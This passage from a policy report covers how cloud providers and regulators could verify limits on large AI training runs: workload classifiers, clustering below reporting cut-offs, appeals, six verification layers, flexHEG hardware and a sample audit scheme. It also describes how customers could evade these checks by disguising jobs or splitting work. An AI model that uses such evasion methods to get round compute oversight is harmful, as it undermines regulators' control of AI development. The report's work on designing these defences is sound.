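|---|---|---|
| 700–749 | 20 | 41 |
| 750–799 | 18 | 6 |

The group below the cut-off has gained 21 customers and the group above it has lost 12. Many of the 12 have probably cut their orders slightly. The other nine may have come from further up, or may each be placing part of a larger order. Some will be honest customers avoiding paperwork. Selling clusters in standard sizes can also make customers gather below a cut-off, so the provider needs figures from before the rule for comparison. This comparison won't detect an evader who stays far below the cut-off. If customers start to gather below a cut-off that the provider has kept secret, the cut-off has probably leaked.

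These measurements help explain a fall in flags. Compliance is the more likely reason if the audits find no real evaders, the provider still catches the mock evaders, and few customers cluster below the cut-off. If the mock evaders get through easily, the provider should assume some customers do too.

### Fairness to lawful customers

Keeping a classifier's settings private makes its flags harder for customers to dispute. Heim and colleagues say that any power to stop a customer's work should come with a process for appeal and correction. A reviewer who knows the private settings and has no part in sales could hear the appeal. The reviewer could tell the customer that the job it declared as a weather simulation looks like training, without explaining how the classifier reached that result. The customer could then show what the job was.

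That may settle one case, but a laboratory with an unusual workload still can't prove that the detector is biased against work like its own. Providers could help by publishing false-alarm rates for different kinds of customer.

Reuel and colleagues warn that tools for monitoring advanced hardware could also be used to spy unreasonably on its legitimate users. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to users of thousands of chips over several months, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Heim and colleagues would have providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of handing over all their measurements. These limits leave small-scale misuse largely unmonitored.

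More indicators also mean more false alarms, so the first response to a flag should be mild. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, and a pause only in extreme cases. A phone call might take an hour of an innocent customer's time, whereas stopping 6,000 chips for a day wastes $288,000 at two dollars per chip-hour.

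### Layered verification and hardware guarantees

Baker and colleagues apply the idea of independence to a whole system of inspection. They describe six "largely independent" layers, each of which could in principle check all four of their claims without the others:

1. security features built into AI chips;
2. taps on the network between chips;
3. sensors that measure physical signals such as power;
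4. programmes for whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence work.

Workload classification is not on the list. They treat it as a supplement, because it gives too coarse a picture to check most rules.

The layers that rely on people can also protect the technical ones, since anyone who tampers with a chip or a sensor usually needs help. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If a violation involved that many people, and each had a 1% chance of reporting it independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people it would be 18%. The 94% may be too optimistic, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, and many people at Volkswagen kept quiet about its emissions cheating. Baker and colleagues add that violations may require fewer people as AI takes over engineering work.

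A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a version of the sealed monitoring processor described earlier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is an overview of the idea, written for ARIA, a British research funding agency. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both adding such processors to existing chips and building them into new ones.

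One well-protected enclosure is easier to defend than many small devices, but an attacker who breaks into it defeats the whole system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through the monitoring processor. The survey argues that such hardware needs only to be tamper-evident, so that any interference by an operator leaves traces, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use.

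In the table below, the first three ratings come from the same survey, published in April 2026 before BIS adopted its November rule, and the rest draw mainly on Baker and colleagues:

| Source of evidence | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Usable now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Identity checks | Needs engineering but no new research | Customers can spread their work among providers |
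| Workload classification | Usable with cooperative customers | Unfamiliar disguises |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable at short notice | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Network taps and physical sensors | Technical problems unsolved | Installing and protecting them in large numbers |
| Security features in chips | Basic versions exist | Probably hackable, and insecure chips may need replacing |
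| FlexHEG | No working prototype | A single point of failure |

Nobody has tested the six-layer design against a determined violator. Baker and colleagues judged the layers "largely independent" based on published work and 18 interviews, and they expect it to remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They count only $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, enough to rent 6,000 chips for about two weeks.

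### One scheme for a cloud company

A cloud company could start now with the sources that are ready. Suppose it has 10,000 customers, sixty of whom rent more than 500 H100s. It could build on the procedure that Heim and colleagues outlined:

1. Before it provides more than 500 chips, the company asks who owns the customer, who is paying, what the chips are for and what the customer rents elsewhere. It publishes this requirement. Starting at 500 also brings in customers who stop just short of BIS's limit of about 750.
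2. It adds up each owner's chips and hours across all linked accounts, and reports the totals to a public office every month.
3. It measures power at its own racks and compares each large job with the customer's description, using settings it keeps private. It acts only on patterns that last for days.
4. Staff outside the sales department question any of the sixty who show at least one of three signs: unexplained ownership or funding, a job that doesn't match its description, or undeclared computing elsewhere.
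5. Each month the company draws six of the sixty by lot, and an independent auditor examines their work in depth.
6. Twice a year, an outside team tries to evade the checks. The private settings expire after twelve months unless the tests support keeping them.

One sign is enough in step 4 because the group is small. At the false-alarm rates used above, the company would question three or four lawful customers, compared with 588 if it applied the same rule to 10,000 customers.

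A customer who trains for ninety days goes through three draws in step 5, so the chance of an audit is 27%. In the earlier inspection game, where a violation was worth $10 million and the penalty was $40 million, a company complied once its chance of getting caught passed 20%. To reach that level, auditors would have to find the violation in about three of every four audits of violators. At a week each, the 72 audits a year would occupy about two people.

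A criminal customer using a shell company would lose only its gain if caught, so a 27% chance of an audit won't deter it. A deposit large enough to deter it would be about $27 million, slightly more than the $26 million it costs to rent 6,000 chips for ninety days, and few honest start-ups could pay that. The cloud company would have to rely instead on the checks in step 1, and refuse access until it knew who was behind the customer.

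Many criminals would never reach 500 chips. The company could check for stolen accounts by phoning a known contact when spending suddenly jumps, and for groups of small accounts by looking for shared payment methods and matching hours of activity. It should suspend suspicious accounts quickly because fines are useless here, and restore them just as quickly when it is wrong.

An established corporation will usually give its real name, and it has assets that a court can seize. It also has engineers who can reshape a job and lawyers who can divide it among subsidiaries. The general duty not to evade and the pooled totals in step 2 matter most here. A senior manager could sign the description of the job, so that a false description puts the manager at risk as well as the shareholders. Employees should have a safe way to contact the regulator directly. If the cloud company owns a stake in the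 customer, an outside body should take over steps 4 and 5.

A firm that owns its data centre controls the billing records, the meters and the staff who read them, so the evidence has to come from outside the firm. The chip maker's sales records show how many chips the firm should have, and the electricity supplier's meter gives a rough idea of how heavily those chips are being used. Heim and colleagues suggest licensing such operators, giving those that comply continued access to advanced chips, and setting up a whistleblower scheme.

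Inspectors could also attach their own probes to randomly chosen servers. If a hidden training run occupied 10% of the servers, thirty probes would have a 96% chance of landing on at least one of them. But a disguise that fooled one probe would probably fool all thirty, because they rely on the same detector. Inspectors would therefore also need a different kind of evidence, which for now would come mostly from employees willing to talk to them.
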